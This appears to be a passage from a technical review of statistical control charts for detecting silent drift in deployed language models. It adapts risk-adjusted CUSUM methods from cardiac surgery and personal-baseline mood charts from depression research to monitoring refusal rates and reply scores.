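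Lowering the threshold for each test to 0.0027 would give the usual average of 370 readings before a false alarm (the ARL0) if the tests were independent. Tests that share the same baseline answers are not independent, and conformal tests with a fixed reference set have the same problem. Leshin and colleagues accumulate evidence with e-values, which normally allow continuous monitoring, but they compare each new set of answers with one baseline set and do not state an ARL0.

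Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, show how to set the thresholds by simulation for any distance between two samples, including MMD. Their chart compares a fixed reference set with the latest W readings. Successive windows share all but one reading, so successive tests are strongly correlated. To achieve an ARL0 of 1,000:

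1. Split the baseline data at random into a reference set and a short artificial stream of 2W − 1 readings. Repeat this thousands of times.
2. Compute the distance for the first full window of each stream, and set the first threshold so that one stream in 1,000 exceeds it.
3. Discard the streams that exceeded it, move the window along by one reading, and set the next threshold from the streams that remain.
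4. Continue until there are W thresholds, and keep the last one for all later readings.

In tests with 1,000 baseline readings and a window of 25, the average run length came within about 1% of the target. Two earlier methods typically missed their targets by 15% to 25%. The new thresholds did not slow the MMD chart's detection of changes.

The simulation assumes independent readings, so it suits fixed prompts better than live traffic. For correlated data, *Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* (2023) computes the MMD between the reference set and each new block of readings, subtracts an allowance that corresponds to k, and adds up the results as a CUSUM does. If numerical scores are enough for the operator, *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* needs no separate baseline. Besides the usual guarantee on ARL0, setting its threshold to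 1,000 limits the chance of a false alarm within the first 30 readings to 3%.

An operator using fixed prompts could collect 1,000 baseline readings in an afternoon, but these wouldn't show how readings vary from day to day. Leshin and colleagues note that server load and hardware can alter the answers of an unchanged model, so the baseline should cover both busy and quiet periods. Otherwise the chart may raise an alarm whenever the servers are busy.

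## Hospital evidence on adjusting for who the patients are

Differences between users don't affect a chart of fixed prompts, but an operator who charts live traffic has to adjust for them. The best-studied example of this kind of adjustment comes from heart surgery. Some patients are far more likely than others to die after an operation, so a plain chart of deaths would raise alarms about the surgeons who take the most high-risk patients. Hospitals therefore use risk adjustment, which compares each outcome with the outcome expected for that patient. This removes most of the false alarms that a change in patients would cause, but the false-alarm rate still depends on who the patients are.

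### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

The standard method comes from Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*. They had records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998, after which 461 patients (6.6%) died within 30 days. Each patient had a Parsonnet score, a number that combines age, diabetes, kidney function and other risks known before the operation. In these data it ran from 0 to 71. The first two years, with 2,218 operations and 143 deaths, served as the baseline period. From them Steiner and colleagues fitted a logistic model for the probability p that a patient with score s would die:

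log(p / (1 − p)) = −3.68 + 0.077s.

The paper misprints the coefficient as 0.77. The model predicts a 2.5% risk of death for a patient with a score of 0 and 86% for a patient with a score of 71.

The chart looks for a change in the odds of death, p/(1 − p). If a surgeon's performance worsens so that every patient's odds are multiplied by Q, a risk of p becomes Qp/(1 − p + Qp). Each patient's contribution to the chart is the logarithm of how much likelier the outcome would be under the worse odds than under the baseline odds. This comes to

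W = y log(Q) − log(1 − p + Qp),

where y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. The rest is the ordinary CUSUM, with W in place of z − k.

Every death adds the same amount, log(Q). Every patient, dead or alive, also takes off an amount that grows with the patient's risk.

Suppose the surgeon wants to detect a doubling of the odds of death, so Q = 2 and each death adds 0.69 to the chart. For a low-risk patient with a Parsonnet score of 0, the chart subtracts 0.024 whatever the outcome, so it rises by 0.67 if the patient dies and falls by 0.024 if the patient lives. A high-risk patient with a score of 50 has a 54% risk of death, and the chart subtracts 0.43, so it rises by 0.26 after a death and falls by 0.43 after a survival. If the chart stands at 1.00 and both patients die, it goes to 1.67 and then 1.93. If both live, it goes to 0.98 and then 0.54. About 28 low-risk survivals cancel one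 low-risk death, and an average surgeon loses about one such patient in 41, so the chart tends to fall.

Adjusting for patient risk removed signals from the charts of real surgeons. Trainees' patients had a death rate of only 2.5%, and an unadjusted chart signalled in March 1995 that the trainees were doing unusually well. The adjusted chart gave no signal, because the trainees had been operating on easier cases. For one experienced surgeon, the unadjusted chart signalled a rise in deaths before the end of 1994, and adjustment removed that signal too. The risk model used for the adjustment was no better than usual for medicine. Given one patient who died and one who lived, it would assign the higher risk to the one who died about 76% of the time.

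Steiner and colleagues found that a simpler chart, which adds up observed deaths minus expected deaths, was much slower than their own. With the same ARL0, it took 485 patients on average to detect a doubling of the odds of death, compared with 215 for their chart.

### Why the false-alarm rate still varies

The risk-adjusted chart compares each patient's outcome with the risk predicted for that patient, but some patients move the chart much more than others. The standard deviation of W is log(Q) × √(p(1 − p)), or 0.11 for the low-risk patient above and 0.35 for the high-risk one. The chart for a surgeon who sees mostly high-risk patients therefore varies more and will reach a fixed limit by chance after fewer patients.

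Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, measured how much this matters. He described the mix of Parsonnet scores by a beta-binomial distribution, which has two adjustable shape parameters, and calculated ARL0 for 102,771 combinations of them. The control limit stayed at 4.54, which gives an ARL0 of 7,500 patients for the baseline mix. ARL0 depended mainly on the average risk score and very little on the shape of the distribution. It fell as average risk rose, so higher-risk mixes had more false alarms. (The paper's abstract states the relationship the wrong way round.)

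The table gives some of Wittenberg's results. The last two columns are for a hospital that chooses a separate limit for each patient mix.

| Patient mix | Average Parsonnet score | ARL0 with the limit fixed at 4.54 (patients) | Limit that gives an ARL0 of 7,500 | Average patients to detect doubled odds with that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial low-risk mix | 2.6 | 12,434 | 4.06 | 296 |
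| Surgeon 5 | 4.3 | 10,759 | 4.20 | 267 |
| All surgeons, 1992–93 (baseline) | 8.9 | 7,500 | 4.54 | 209 |
| Surgeon 2 | 12.5 | 6,063 | 4.75 | 179 |
| Artificial high-risk mix | 19.4 | 4,342 | 5.07 | 142 |

The artificial high-risk mix produces 73% more false alarms than the baseline. Tian and colleagues earlier found the same trend on a smaller scale by resampling patients from five parts of the same data. These parts included the higher-scoring half, the lower-scoring half and the patients of two individual surgeons. The differences between surgeons were much larger than the changes in the hospital as a whole over time. Wittenberg found ARL0 between 6,713 and 7,974 using the mix of each year from 1994 to 1998.

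He also simulated single runs in which the mix changed after 200 patients. In one, the patients became riskier while the surgeon's performance stayed the same, and the chart raised a false alarm at patient 349. This run makes false alarms look more likely than they are, because with an ARL0 of 4,342 the chance of one within 149 patients is about 3%. In another run, the odds of death doubled just as the patients became less risky, and the chart did not detect the doubling.

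Charts tuned to detect small changes vary more with the patient mix than charts tuned to detect large ones. This matters for language models because their operators usually have enough data to look for changes much smaller than a doubling of the odds.

The betting argument described earlier gives a guarantee that holds for any mix of patients. If the risks are correct, the exponential of W is the payoff of a fair bet for every patient, so a limit of 4.54 guarantees an ARL0 of at least 94 patients. That is far below the true figures in the table. To guarantee 7,500, the hospital would have to raise the limit to 8.9, and would then take more than twice as long to detect a doubling of the odds.

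### A new limit for each patient

Zhang and Woodall (2015), in *Dynamic probability control limits for risk-adjusted Bernoulli CUSUM charts*, let the limit move with the patients. They hold constant the conditional false-alarm probability, which is the chance that an unchanged surgeon's chart crosses the limit at this patient, given that it has not crossed before. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, set out such a procedure for a generalised version of Steiner's chart:

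1. Start several thousand artificial charts at zero.
2. When a patient with risk p arrives, simulate an outcome for each artificial chart, with a probability p of death, and update the chart.
3. Set the limit so that a chosen fraction α of the artificial charts lies above it.
4. Compare the real chart with this limit. If it is below, discard the artificial charts that crossed, and replace them with copies of randomly chosen charts that did not.
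5. Repeat for the next patient.

If α is 1/7,500, ARL0 is about 7,500 for any sequence of patients. The procedure uses only the risks of the patients who arrive, so nobody has to predict the future mix of patients. Cobb and colleagues' thresholds for comparing texts are based on the same idea, but they become roughly constant after a short initial period.

In Zhang and Woodall's simulations, charts with dynamic limits had the intended ARL0 for patient populations with different risks. Franck and colleagues tested their version with α = 0.005, which should give an ARL0 of 200 readings. In eight settings with correct predictions, the actual ARL0 was between 205 and 234. It was slightly too long because yes-or-no outcomes allow the chart to take only certain values, so the limit cannot always leave exactly the intended fraction above it. Some of their tests varied the number of outcomes per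 reading. Handling this variation is useful for live traffic because the limits can then adapt to quiet weekends as well as to risky requests.

Even with dynamic limits, a real decline takes longer to detect in a surgeon with low-risk patients, because few of them die and each survival provides little information. In the table, when every mix has the same ARL0, detecting a doubling of the odds of death takes about twice as many patients for the lowest-risk mix as for the highest-risk mix.

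A hospital with very few patients may have no usable limit. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, simulated charts for hospitals in Bavaria. For each type of hospital, defined by its number of patients and their risks, they chose one limit for the whole year. They set each limit to give a fixed probability of a false alarm during the year, between 0.1% and 5%. This mostly worked for hospitals with 42 or 105 relevant patients a year. For a hospital with seven low-risk patients, the procedure chose a limit of zero, so the chart raised an alarm at every patient. An operator with a separate refusal chart for each customer could have the same problem with customers who rarely use the model.

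### When the risk model is wrong

All these methods treat the predicted risks as correct. Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, tested what happens when the hospital estimates them from limited data. They drew 1,000 baselines, each with 760 patients and about 50 deaths, and used each baseline to choose a limit intended to give an ARL0 of 1,000 patients. The true ARL0 ranged from 564 to 1,420. Increasing the deaths per baseline to about 250 reduced the standard deviation of the true ARL0 from 132 patients to 57.

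These figures probably understate the problem. Jones and Steiner used each estimated model to choose the control limit, but calculated ARL0 as though the hospital scored its patients with the true model. A real hospital would use the estimated model for both. With 50 deaths, the standard error of the death rate is about 14% of the rate. By a rough calculation, even with the correct limit, ARL0 would be about 600 if the true odds of death were 14% higher than the model predicts, and about 1,900 if they were 14% lower. About one baseline in three would be off by at least this much.

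Most of the error comes from the overall death rate, and relatively little from how the risk is divided among patients. Jones and Steiner found the error remained large even when every patient had the same risk. An operator monitoring refusals should therefore make sure the predictions add up to the right total before trying to improve them for individual users.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the shape of the risk model. The logistic model assumes that each extra point on the Parsonnet score multiplies the odds of death by the same factor. Knoth, Wittenberg and Gan (2019), in *Risk-adjusted CUSUM charts under model error*, replaced this assumption with a more flexible curve and calculated the effect of using the wrong model. It doubled the false-alarm rate for some patient mixes and made little difference for others. A model that fits the baseline patients well can still be badly wrong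 for a group that was rare at baseline and later becomes common.

Dynamic limits reduce the effect of estimation error but don't remove it. *Reduction of the Effect of Estimation Error on In-control Performance* (2017) reports a smaller effect than with a fixed limit in every scenario tested. The effect depended most on the intended ARL0, the size of the baseline and how often deaths occurred.

Individual surgeons also differ in ways that the patients' risks don't explain. Fu (2017), in *Some Issues Using Risk-Adjusted Cumulative Sum Control Charting Procedures*, points out that dynamic limits were designed for an average surgeon, and proposes estimating each surgeon's performance from past operations. If a surgeon's patients always have 20% higher odds of death than they would with an average surgeon, Steiner's chart with a limit of 4.54 would have an ARL0 of roughly 2,000 patients instead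 of 7,500. The extra alarms might be useful for finding poor surgeons, but they would be false alarms for someone looking for a change. Similarly, a language model that always refuses more than other models hasn't drifted, so an operator should fit the risk model to the particular language model being monitored.

### A version for language models

No published work appears to use a risk-adjusted control chart to detect drift in a language model, though several recent studies cover part of the problem. Prinster and colleagues' weighted betting test, described earlier, adjusts for a change in inputs, but they tested it on tables and images. Franck and colleagues extend Steiner's method to predictions from machine-learning models. They use it to check whether an image classifier's stated probabilities match the true outcomes. An operator monitoring refusals would apply the same mathematics to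 one model's predictions of another model's behaviour.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors the error rate of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small question-answering model, without adjusting for how hard the questions are. After 200 readings, the researchers added questions that the model could not answer, and the monitor raised an alarm after about 500 readings on average. The alarm is useful for detecting that users are getting worse answers, but the model had not changed. A risk-adjusted chart should not raise an alarm because of the harder questions, provided that its risk model rates them as harder.

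To build one for refusals, the operator would use conversations from the baseline period to fit a model that predicts whether a conversation will end in a refusal. Its inputs could include the topic and language of the first message, the type of account and a classifier's rating of how sensitive the request is. The wording of the request may also matter. In an experiment on classifying borrowers by risk, *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) found that rewording the prompt could substantially change a language model's answers even when the facts and rules stayed the same. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes robust measurement of how users' prompts change after deployment as an open problem, so the operator shouldn't expect a list of topics to capture everything.

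In the earlier example, growth in the often-refused group made the unadjusted chart give a false alarm every four days. With a risk model that includes both groups' refusal rates, the same growth would lower the ARL0 of a risk-adjusted CUSUM with Q = 2 by only about a fifth. This drop happens because riskier conversations move the chart more, and dynamic limits would remove it. Reweighting by group also works in this example, but a risk model can use many features at once, including ones that don't divide users into groups.

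The method assumes that outcomes are independent once the risks are known, which is reasonable for surgical patients who each have one operation. Chatbot users who retry refused requests violate this assumption. To account for this, the operator could count only one conversation per user per day, or set the control limits by simulation, resampling whole users from the baseline.

Steiner's chart also misses changes that move refusals from one group to another. Suppose an update doubles the refusal rate of the often-refused group from 14% to 28% and lowers everyone else's from 4% to 2.4%. The overall rate stays at 5%. Because each refusal adds the same amount to the chart regardless of who received it, the chart behaves on average as though nothing had happened. Franck and colleagues' more general version can look for this. It replaces each predicted probability p with

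g = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

With γ = 1 and δ = Q, this is Steiner's chart. A γ above 1 spreads the groups' odds further apart, and γ = 2 with δ of about 14.5 closely matches the change in the example. The operator would have to anticipate such a change, though separate charts for the two groups would also reveal it.

### Adjusting away the drift

The inputs to a risk model, like the groups used for reweighting, should be things the monitored model could not have influenced. Violations of this rule can be harder to spot in a risk model because it can use many features.

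Suppose an AI judge reads each finished conversation and labels it "contentious" or not, and the risk model uses this label. In the baseline period, 10% of conversations are contentious. The deployed model refuses in 41% of those and in 1% of the others, so it refuses in 5% overall. Then an update makes it refuse some harmless requests. The users argue, so the judge labels their conversations contentious, and the contentious share rises to 20%. The risk model now predicts refusals in 0.2 × 41% + 0.8 × 1% = 9% of conversations. If the true rate has also risen to 9%, the chart shows no change, although refusals have nearly doubled. Statisticians call a variable like this label a mediator, because it lies on the path from the cause to the effect.

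Adjusting for later messages can hide part of a change even when the operator scores every reply separately. Suppose the model refuses 4% of first messages, every refused user tries once more, and the model refuses half of those second attempts. Per 1,000 conversations, that makes 40 refusals of first messages and 20 of second attempts. An update then doubles the refusal rate for first messages to 8%, which raises those numbers to 80 and 40. A risk model that accounts for second attempts would predict 40 refusals of first messages and 40 of the 80 second attempts, so the actual total of 120 is 1.5 times the predicted total of 80. A chart of first replies alone would show twice the predicted number.

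The safest rule is to predict from what is known before the model's first reply, much as the Parsonnet score uses what doctors know before the operation. Even a first message can reflect the model's earlier behaviour, since people may stop asking questions that it refuses. Adjusting for the topic doesn't hide the drift in that case, because the operator still compares each question with similar questions from the baseline, but there are fewer of the affected questions to count. Xie's proposal to monitor the distribution of scores given what came before uses the same comparison, but the operator must decide how much of what came before to include.

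Adjusting for a user's history can also hide a change in the model, but more slowly. A person's refusal rate over the past 30 days would predict the next refusal well, but a month after an update, that rate reflects the updated model. If the update increased refusals, the expected number will have risen along with the actual number, and the chart can miss the change. The operator can avoid this by freezing each user's history at the end of the baseline period, although the frozen figure will become less accurate as people's habits change. Any classifier that labels topics or sensitivity also needs to stay frozen.

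Steiner and colleagues warn that a surgeon can exaggerate subjective risk factors, knowingly or not, until the results always look better than predicted. The Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and how hard the arteries are to operate on partly for this reason. Steiner's data were also distorted because when a trainee's operation went badly, an experienced surgeon took over and the records counted the patient as the experienced surgeon's. This made trainees look better than they were and their supervisors look worse. A chatbot that passes difficult conversations to a stronger model would create the same bias, unless the operator counts each conversation under the model that received its first message.

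Refitting the risk model can absorb drift just as a moving baseline does, and Steiner and colleagues criticise an earlier hospital chart for this reason. Jones and Steiner nevertheless suggest continuing to update the model when the baseline is short, using only data from periods when performance was normal. When drift is silent, the operator isn't told which periods those are. An operator who also runs a fixed probe set could refit the model only on periods when the answers to its prompts stayed the same, but any change the prompts miss would still enter the new baseline.

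## Psychology evidence on a separate baseline for each person

Psychologists chart people's moods to detect signs that depression is about to return. Participants rate their feelings on a phone several times a day, and each has a separate chart whose baseline comes from a period when they were well. An AI operator who kept one chart per user would face nearly the same statistical problems, especially how to set a baseline for someone with little past data.

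The charts have had some success with real patients. In *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* (2023), 41 formerly depressed people reported their moods for four months while coming off antidepressants. The first 28 days were the baseline, and EWMA charts tracked the rest. Twenty-two people relapsed. A chart of repetitive negative thinking signalled beforehand in 18 of them, but also in 8 of the 19 who stayed well. A chart of tense, agitated feelings signalled in 10 of the 22 and only 2 of the 19. A chart with an ARL0 of 370 days would give false alarms to about four of 19 unchanged people over the same monitoring period. Some of the eight people who stayed well despite a signal about negative thinking may have had real mood changes that didn't end in relapse. *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis* sums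 up related work on depression as giving useful warnings with limited sensitivity and moderate accuracy.

### Mood ratings as a model for user scores

Mood ratings violate most of the assumptions behind a control chart, and one user's chatbot scores would probably violate them in the same ways. The ratings are few, since a typical study of this kind has a baseline of a week or less. They are skewed, because healthy people report little anger or sadness most of the time, much as most conversations contain no refusal. They have gaps at night and whenever someone ignores the phone. They are also correlated in time, because a bad mood at noon is often still there at two o'clock.

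Schat, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2023) simulated ratings with these features and compared six charts. Three tracked a single emotion (Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA), and three were their multivariate counterparts, including Hotelling's T-squared. For small to moderate rises in the mean, the EWMA and CUSUM charts clearly outperformed the Shewhart and T-squared charts. In *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes*, a tutorial based partly on these simulations, Smit, Schat and Ceulemans (2022) prefer the EWMA to the CUSUM mainly because its limits are easier to calculate. The simulations also suggested that the single-emotion EWMA needs a baseline of at least 50 days, and that multivariate charts need a longer one.

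Both papers recommend charting each day's average instead of each rating. Daily averages are less skewed and less correlated, and a missed rating makes an average less precise but doesn't leave a gap in the series. Averaging also makes a change larger relative to the standard deviation. If a person gives ten independent ratings a day, the standard deviation of the daily average is that of a single rating divided by √10, so a rise of 0.25 standard deviations in single ratings is a rise of 0.79 standard deviations in the daily average.

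That last benefit is smaller than it seems, because the chart now gets one reading a day instead of ten. Suppose both versions have an ARL0 of 370 days and the ratings are independent and normally distributed. A one-sided Shewhart chart takes about 151 days to detect the rise from single ratings and 43 days from daily averages. A CUSUM tuned to the rise takes about 12 days either way, since it already adds up evidence over many readings. An EWMA also benefits from daily averages if its weight λ stays at 0.1, because it effectively averages about 19 readings, which cover two days of single ratings but almost three weeks of daily averages. For CUSUM and EWMA charts, the main reason to average by day is that real ratings are skewed, patchy and correlated.

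Correlation between ratings from the same day also shrinks the apparent gain. This is the same design effect as before, with days in place of users. If that correlation is 0.2, the rise of 0.25 becomes 0.47 instead of 0.79.

### Charts for variability

A person's mood can become more erratic without becoming worse on average, and so can a model's answers. Schat, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting the Onset of Depression With Limited Baseline Data Only*, describe a simple extension that plots the standard deviation of each day's ratings on an EWMA chart. They note that using this chart alongside one of daily averages has helped to predict depression.

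The same research group tested several versions in simulations. Charts of the daily variance detected increases in variability best, and charts of the logarithm of the standard deviation detected decreases best. Charts of the standard deviation itself detected both about equally well. None signaled when only the average changed.

An older alternative charts the squared distance of each individual rating from the baseline mean, and it can fail when the average and the variability change together. Suppose an update makes a model's replies one standard deviation longer on average and cuts the standard deviation of their length by 80%. The average squared distance is then 1² + 0.2² = 1.04 times the baseline variance, so the chart barely moves. In the simulations, the chart took extremely long to detect this combination.

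A multivariate EWMA chart can track the daily average and the daily variability together, but it gives more false alarms. With 100 baseline days and limits set for an ARL0 of 370 days, the actual ARL0 was about 220 days for the multivariate charts, compared with 308 to 330 for charts of a single daily statistic. The multivariate charts also need a covariance estimate, and 100 days were too few for a good one.

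### Borrowing a baseline from other people

A new patient may have only a few days of ratings, and a new customer only a few conversations. A baseline from so little data is unreliable, while the population average ignores the fact that people differ. A multilevel baseline is a compromise between the two. If a person's n readings average x̄ and the population mean is μ, then

baseline = w x̄ + (1 − w) μ, with w = nB / (nB + W),

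where B is the between-person variance and W is the within-person variance. The weight w on the person's own average rises as readings accumulate. It is also higher when people differ a lot from one another, because the population average is then a poor guide to any one of them. The two averages count equally when n = W/B.

If a person's ten readings average 8, the population mean is 5, the between-person variance is 1 and the within-person variance is 9, the weight on their own average is 10/(10 + 9) = 0.53. The baseline is then 0.53 × 8 + 0.47 × 5, or about 6.6. Statisticians call this pull toward the population mean shrinkage. Shrinkage makes sense because true averages as high as 8 are very rare in this population, so most people with ten readings like these have a lower true average and happened to get high readings. Averaged over everyone, shrinkage cuts the expected squared error of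 the baseline from 0.90 to 0.47.

Shrinkage also helps with rare behaviours. In the earlier example, a customer had no refusals in 36 conversations, so the first refusal would set off an alarm. If the population refusal rate is 5% and the intraclass correlation is 0.05, W/B is 19, and the customer's own record gets a weight of 36/55. This raises the customer's baseline from zero to 1.7%, so one refusal is only unusual.

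### The 2024 test of multilevel baselines

In 2024, Schat and colleagues compared multilevel and personal baselines using ratings of negative emotions on a scale from 0 to 100. They applied both to 145 healthy participants in a two-week study, each with a baseline of between two and seven days. The multilevel baselines also used data from 762 healthy participants in five other studies.

Their model also lets the within-person variance differ between people, and shrinks each person's estimated variance toward a typical value. In the five borrowed studies, people's average levels had a standard deviation of 7.93, and a typical person's daily averages varied around that person's level with a standard deviation of 4.53. By the formula above, a person's own average gets a weight of about 86% after two days and 96% after seven. These weights are high because people differ so much in their usual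 mood that the population average adds little to the estimate of one person's mean.

Borrowed data helps more with estimating the standard deviation, which is harder to estimate from a few days. With two baseline days, borrowing reduced the mean squared error of the estimated standard deviation from 17.4 to 7.4. For the mean, borrowing reduced the error slightly with two days (38.5 against 39.5) and increased it from three days onward. One reason is that the borrowed data came from a population with a lower average, 12.6 compared with 19.1. The two-week study had asked about more emotions, including tiredness and exhaustion, which people report more often. An operator who borrowed reply lengths from a different product could have the same problem.

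The comparison also slightly favors personal averages over borrowing. Schat and colleagues treated each person's average over all 14 days as the true value, and those 14 days included the baseline days. A personal average from seven of the days therefore looks more accurate than it is. If days are independent, its measured squared error is half its real squared error.

They tested detection by simulating 31 days of monitoring for each of the 145 people, with a lasting rise in negative mood from the first day for 73 of them. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times. The chart was a one-sided EWMA with λ = 0.1. The table shows the share of people for whom the chart signalled at least once. A small rise is 0.25 standard deviations of single ratings, and a moderate one is 0.5.

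| Baseline | Small rise detected | Moderate rise detected | False alarm in unchanged people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days, personal | 58% | 78% | 44% |
| 2 days, multilevel | 63% | 81% | 47% |
| 4 days, personal | 58% | 92% | 44% |
| 4 days, multilevel | 63% | 92% | 46% |
| 7 days, personal | 67% | 100% | 45% |
| 7 days, multilevel | 72% | 100% | 46% |
| True values known | 99% | 100% | 46% |

Multilevel baselines caught about five more small rises in every hundred than personal baselines did, and gave one or two more false alarms per hundred unchanged people. Overall predictive performance hardly differed. Schat and colleagues measured it by the correlation between having a real change and getting an alarm, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For small rises, the correlation was 0.14 with personal baselines and 0.16 with multilevel ones when there were two baseline days,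 and 0.22 and 0.26 when there were seven. For moderate rises, the two methods differed by at most 0.03, and personal baselines did slightly better from four days onward.

Some of the extra sensitivity probably comes from the mismatch between the populations. Shrinking estimates toward an average that is too low lowers the limits for most people, which produces more true and false alarms. When Schat and colleagues instead borrowed information from the other participants in the same study, whose average was right, sensitivity was lower and there were slightly fewer false alarms.

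The false-alarm rates in the table are puzzlingly high. A chart with the intended ARL0 of 370 days should give a false alarm to at most about 8% of unchanged people in 31 days, but the simulated rate was 46% even when the chart used each person's true mean and standard deviation. The paper attributes early false alarms to the skewed distribution of run lengths, but the 8% figure already allows for that. The differences between methods are therefore more useful than the absolute rates. Those differences are small, so borrowing would probably help an operator little when users differ as much as these people did.

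Combining each person's own average with the population's may help more with language models than with the mood data. If the intraclass correlation for reply length were 0.05, a customer would need 19 conversations before their own average counted for as much as the population's. In the mood data, a person's own average counted for more than the population's after one day.

### Who gets the extra false alarms

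Shrinkage improves baselines on average but makes them worse for unusual people. In the earlier example, the population mean is 5 and people's true averages have a standard deviation of 1. Someone whose true average is 7 gets an expected baseline of about 6.05 from ten readings. Even if nothing changes, that person's later readings average 0.95 above the baseline, or 0.32 of their own standard deviation. On a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, an error of that size cuts ARL0 from about 930 readings to 95.

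For someone whose true average is 3, the baseline is too high, so the chart almost never raises a false alarm, but it takes about 20 readings instead of 10 to detect a rise of one standard deviation. On a chart that watches for falls, this person gets frequent false alarms, and detection is slow for the person whose baseline is too low.

Personal baselines produce errors just as large, but who gets them is random. The standard error of a ten-reading average is also 0.32 standard deviations, so one person in six has a baseline at least that much too low. Shrinkage halves that share to about one in twelve across the whole population, but raises it to one in two among people whose true average is 7. A personal baseline has the smaller expected squared error for people more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the population mean, roughly 9% of the total.

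For a chatbot, the users who usually get more refusals than others might be novelists who write about crime or customers who write in a language the model handles badly. These users would trigger most of the false alarms about rising refusals, and an operator who learned to dismiss those alarms would miss real changes affecting these users. A summary of false alarms across all users would not reveal this problem, because the total can fall while the rate for unusual users rises.

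Schat and colleagues suggest adding personal characteristics to the model, so that each baseline moves toward the average for similar people. A novelist's baseline, for example, would move toward the average for novelists. They would also accept the extra false alarms where an alarm leads only to something easy and harmless, such as a follow-up question. The same reasoning would apply to an operator who first responds to an alarm by automatically running a batch of test prompts.

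*Warning signals for mental health problems in at‐risk young adults* (2024) goes further and suggests that norms from the general population might be enough to monitor individuals, which amounts to setting w to zero. This can work for finding people who are unwell, because unusually high distress is concerning whether or not it is new. But using it to detect drift would bring back the problem of common limits, under which a few unusual users cause most of the false alarms.

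### Charts that allow for context

People feel worse after a quarrel and better at weekends, and both effects count as noise in a chart that doesn't adjust for them. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026), in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, tested two ways to remove such effects. The first sorts the baseline days into four kinds, by whether a negative event happened and whether it was a weekend, then compares each new reading with the mean and standard deviation for that kind of day. The second fits a regression to the baseline, with events and weekends as predictors, and charts the difference between each reading and its predicted value.

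The study simulated one mood rating a day, with a standard deviation of 10 points before any context effects. Negative events occurred on a fifth or a third of days and raised the rating by 5 to 15 points. Weekends lowered it by 1.5 to 6.5 points. The baseline had 300 readings, and the study ran 100,000 simulations for each of 1,008 combinations of conditions.

The adjusted charts gave their first false alarms about as late as the standard EWMA, after more than 370 readings on average, but detected real changes up to 16 readings sooner. The gain was largest when context had strong effects and the change was small. The standard EWMA was slower because context inflates its standard deviation. With the strongest effects, the standard deviation rises from 10 points to about 12.6, so a lasting rise of 5 points is a shift of 0.4 standard deviations instead of 0.5.

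Events were equally common during and after the baseline, so the ordinary limits already allowed for them and adjusting for events didn't reduce false alarms. But if 15-point events went from a fifth of days to a third, the average rating would rise by two points, and the ARL0 of an unadjusted CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would fall to roughly a quarter of its intended value. Adjustment should prevent these false alarms, though Schreuder and colleagues didn't test that case. A change in the mix of users creates the same problem.

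The adjustment depends on accurate records. When 10% to 30% of days were recorded wrongly, either by marking an event that hadn't happened or by missing one that had, the adjusted charts gave false alarms sooner, and the harm was greatest where events had strong effects. A day with an unrecorded quarrel, for example, looks like an unexplained bad day. For a language model, the day of the week comes from a clock and is nearly always right, but a classifier has to guess whether a request is sensitive. Adjusting for that guess is only worthwhile if the classifier is fairly accurate and sensitivity has a large effect on the score.

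Sorting days into kinds also leaves few baseline days of some kinds. If a fifth of days have events, only about 17 of 300 baseline days would be weekend days with an event, and a 28-day baseline would have one or two.

Schreuder and colleagues also tried the charts on a man who relapsed into depression after 127 days of recording, while he was coming off antidepressants. For ten of twelve moods, all three charts signalled at about the same time. The chart that sorted days into kinds signalled 25 days earlier for suspicion, and it was the only one to signal for loneliness. Both warnings were short-lived. In the baseline, his loneliness ratings had a variance of 0.07 on weekdays with negative events, compared with 0.27 overall, so high ratings on those days counted for much more. The low variance was estimated from only part of a 41-day baseline and could be due to chance, in which case the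 extra alarm for loneliness may have been false.

As with refusals, adjusting for events can hide the change the chart is meant to detect. Depression may lead to more quarrels, for example, but the simulations assumed that it did not affect how often events occurred.

### When the model changes and the person does not

Therapists want to detect changes in a person, but an operator looking for silent drift wants to detect changes in the model, so an alarm caused by a change in the user is false. For example, a user who takes up crime writing may get more refusals from the same model. Comparing those refusals with the user's own baseline can't show whether the user changed or the model was updated.

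Unlike a change in one person, a model update usually affects many users at once, so it shows up much sooner on a pooled chart of all users' deviations from their own baselines than on a single user's chart. Suppose an update shifts each user's scores by a quarter of a standard deviation and users vary independently. With 145 users, the number in Schat and colleagues' study, a Shewhart chart of the pooled average signals after about two readings, compared with about 280 for a single user's chart.

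The errors that shrinkage causes for high-scoring and low-scoring people largely cancel in a pooled average over everyone, provided the population mean is right. If it is wrong, every baseline is off in the same direction. In the mood data, the borrowed mean was 6.5 points too low, which after two baseline days would put the average baseline about 0.9 points too low. That is a fifth of a typical person's standard deviation but 2.4 standard deviations of an average over 145 such people, so the pooled chart would give a false alarm on more than one day in four. An operator can avoid this by setting the center line from the pooled average's past values for the same users, instead of assuming it is zero.

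A shift shared by many users does not prove that the model was updated, because exams, elections and public holidays can change what many people ask for in the same week. The pooled chart therefore needs the same adjustments for user mix and context as any other chart of live traffic.

Users who join after an update have only ever used the changed model, so their personal baselines contain the whole change and the chart cannot detect it. A multilevel baseline contains only part of the change if its population mean comes from before the update. With w at 0.53, as in the example, the newcomers' later readings would lie above their baselines by 47% of the change on average, and averaging over many newcomers could reveal this gap. But the same gap would appear without any update if newcomers differed from earlier users.

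## Experiments on AI systems with known changes

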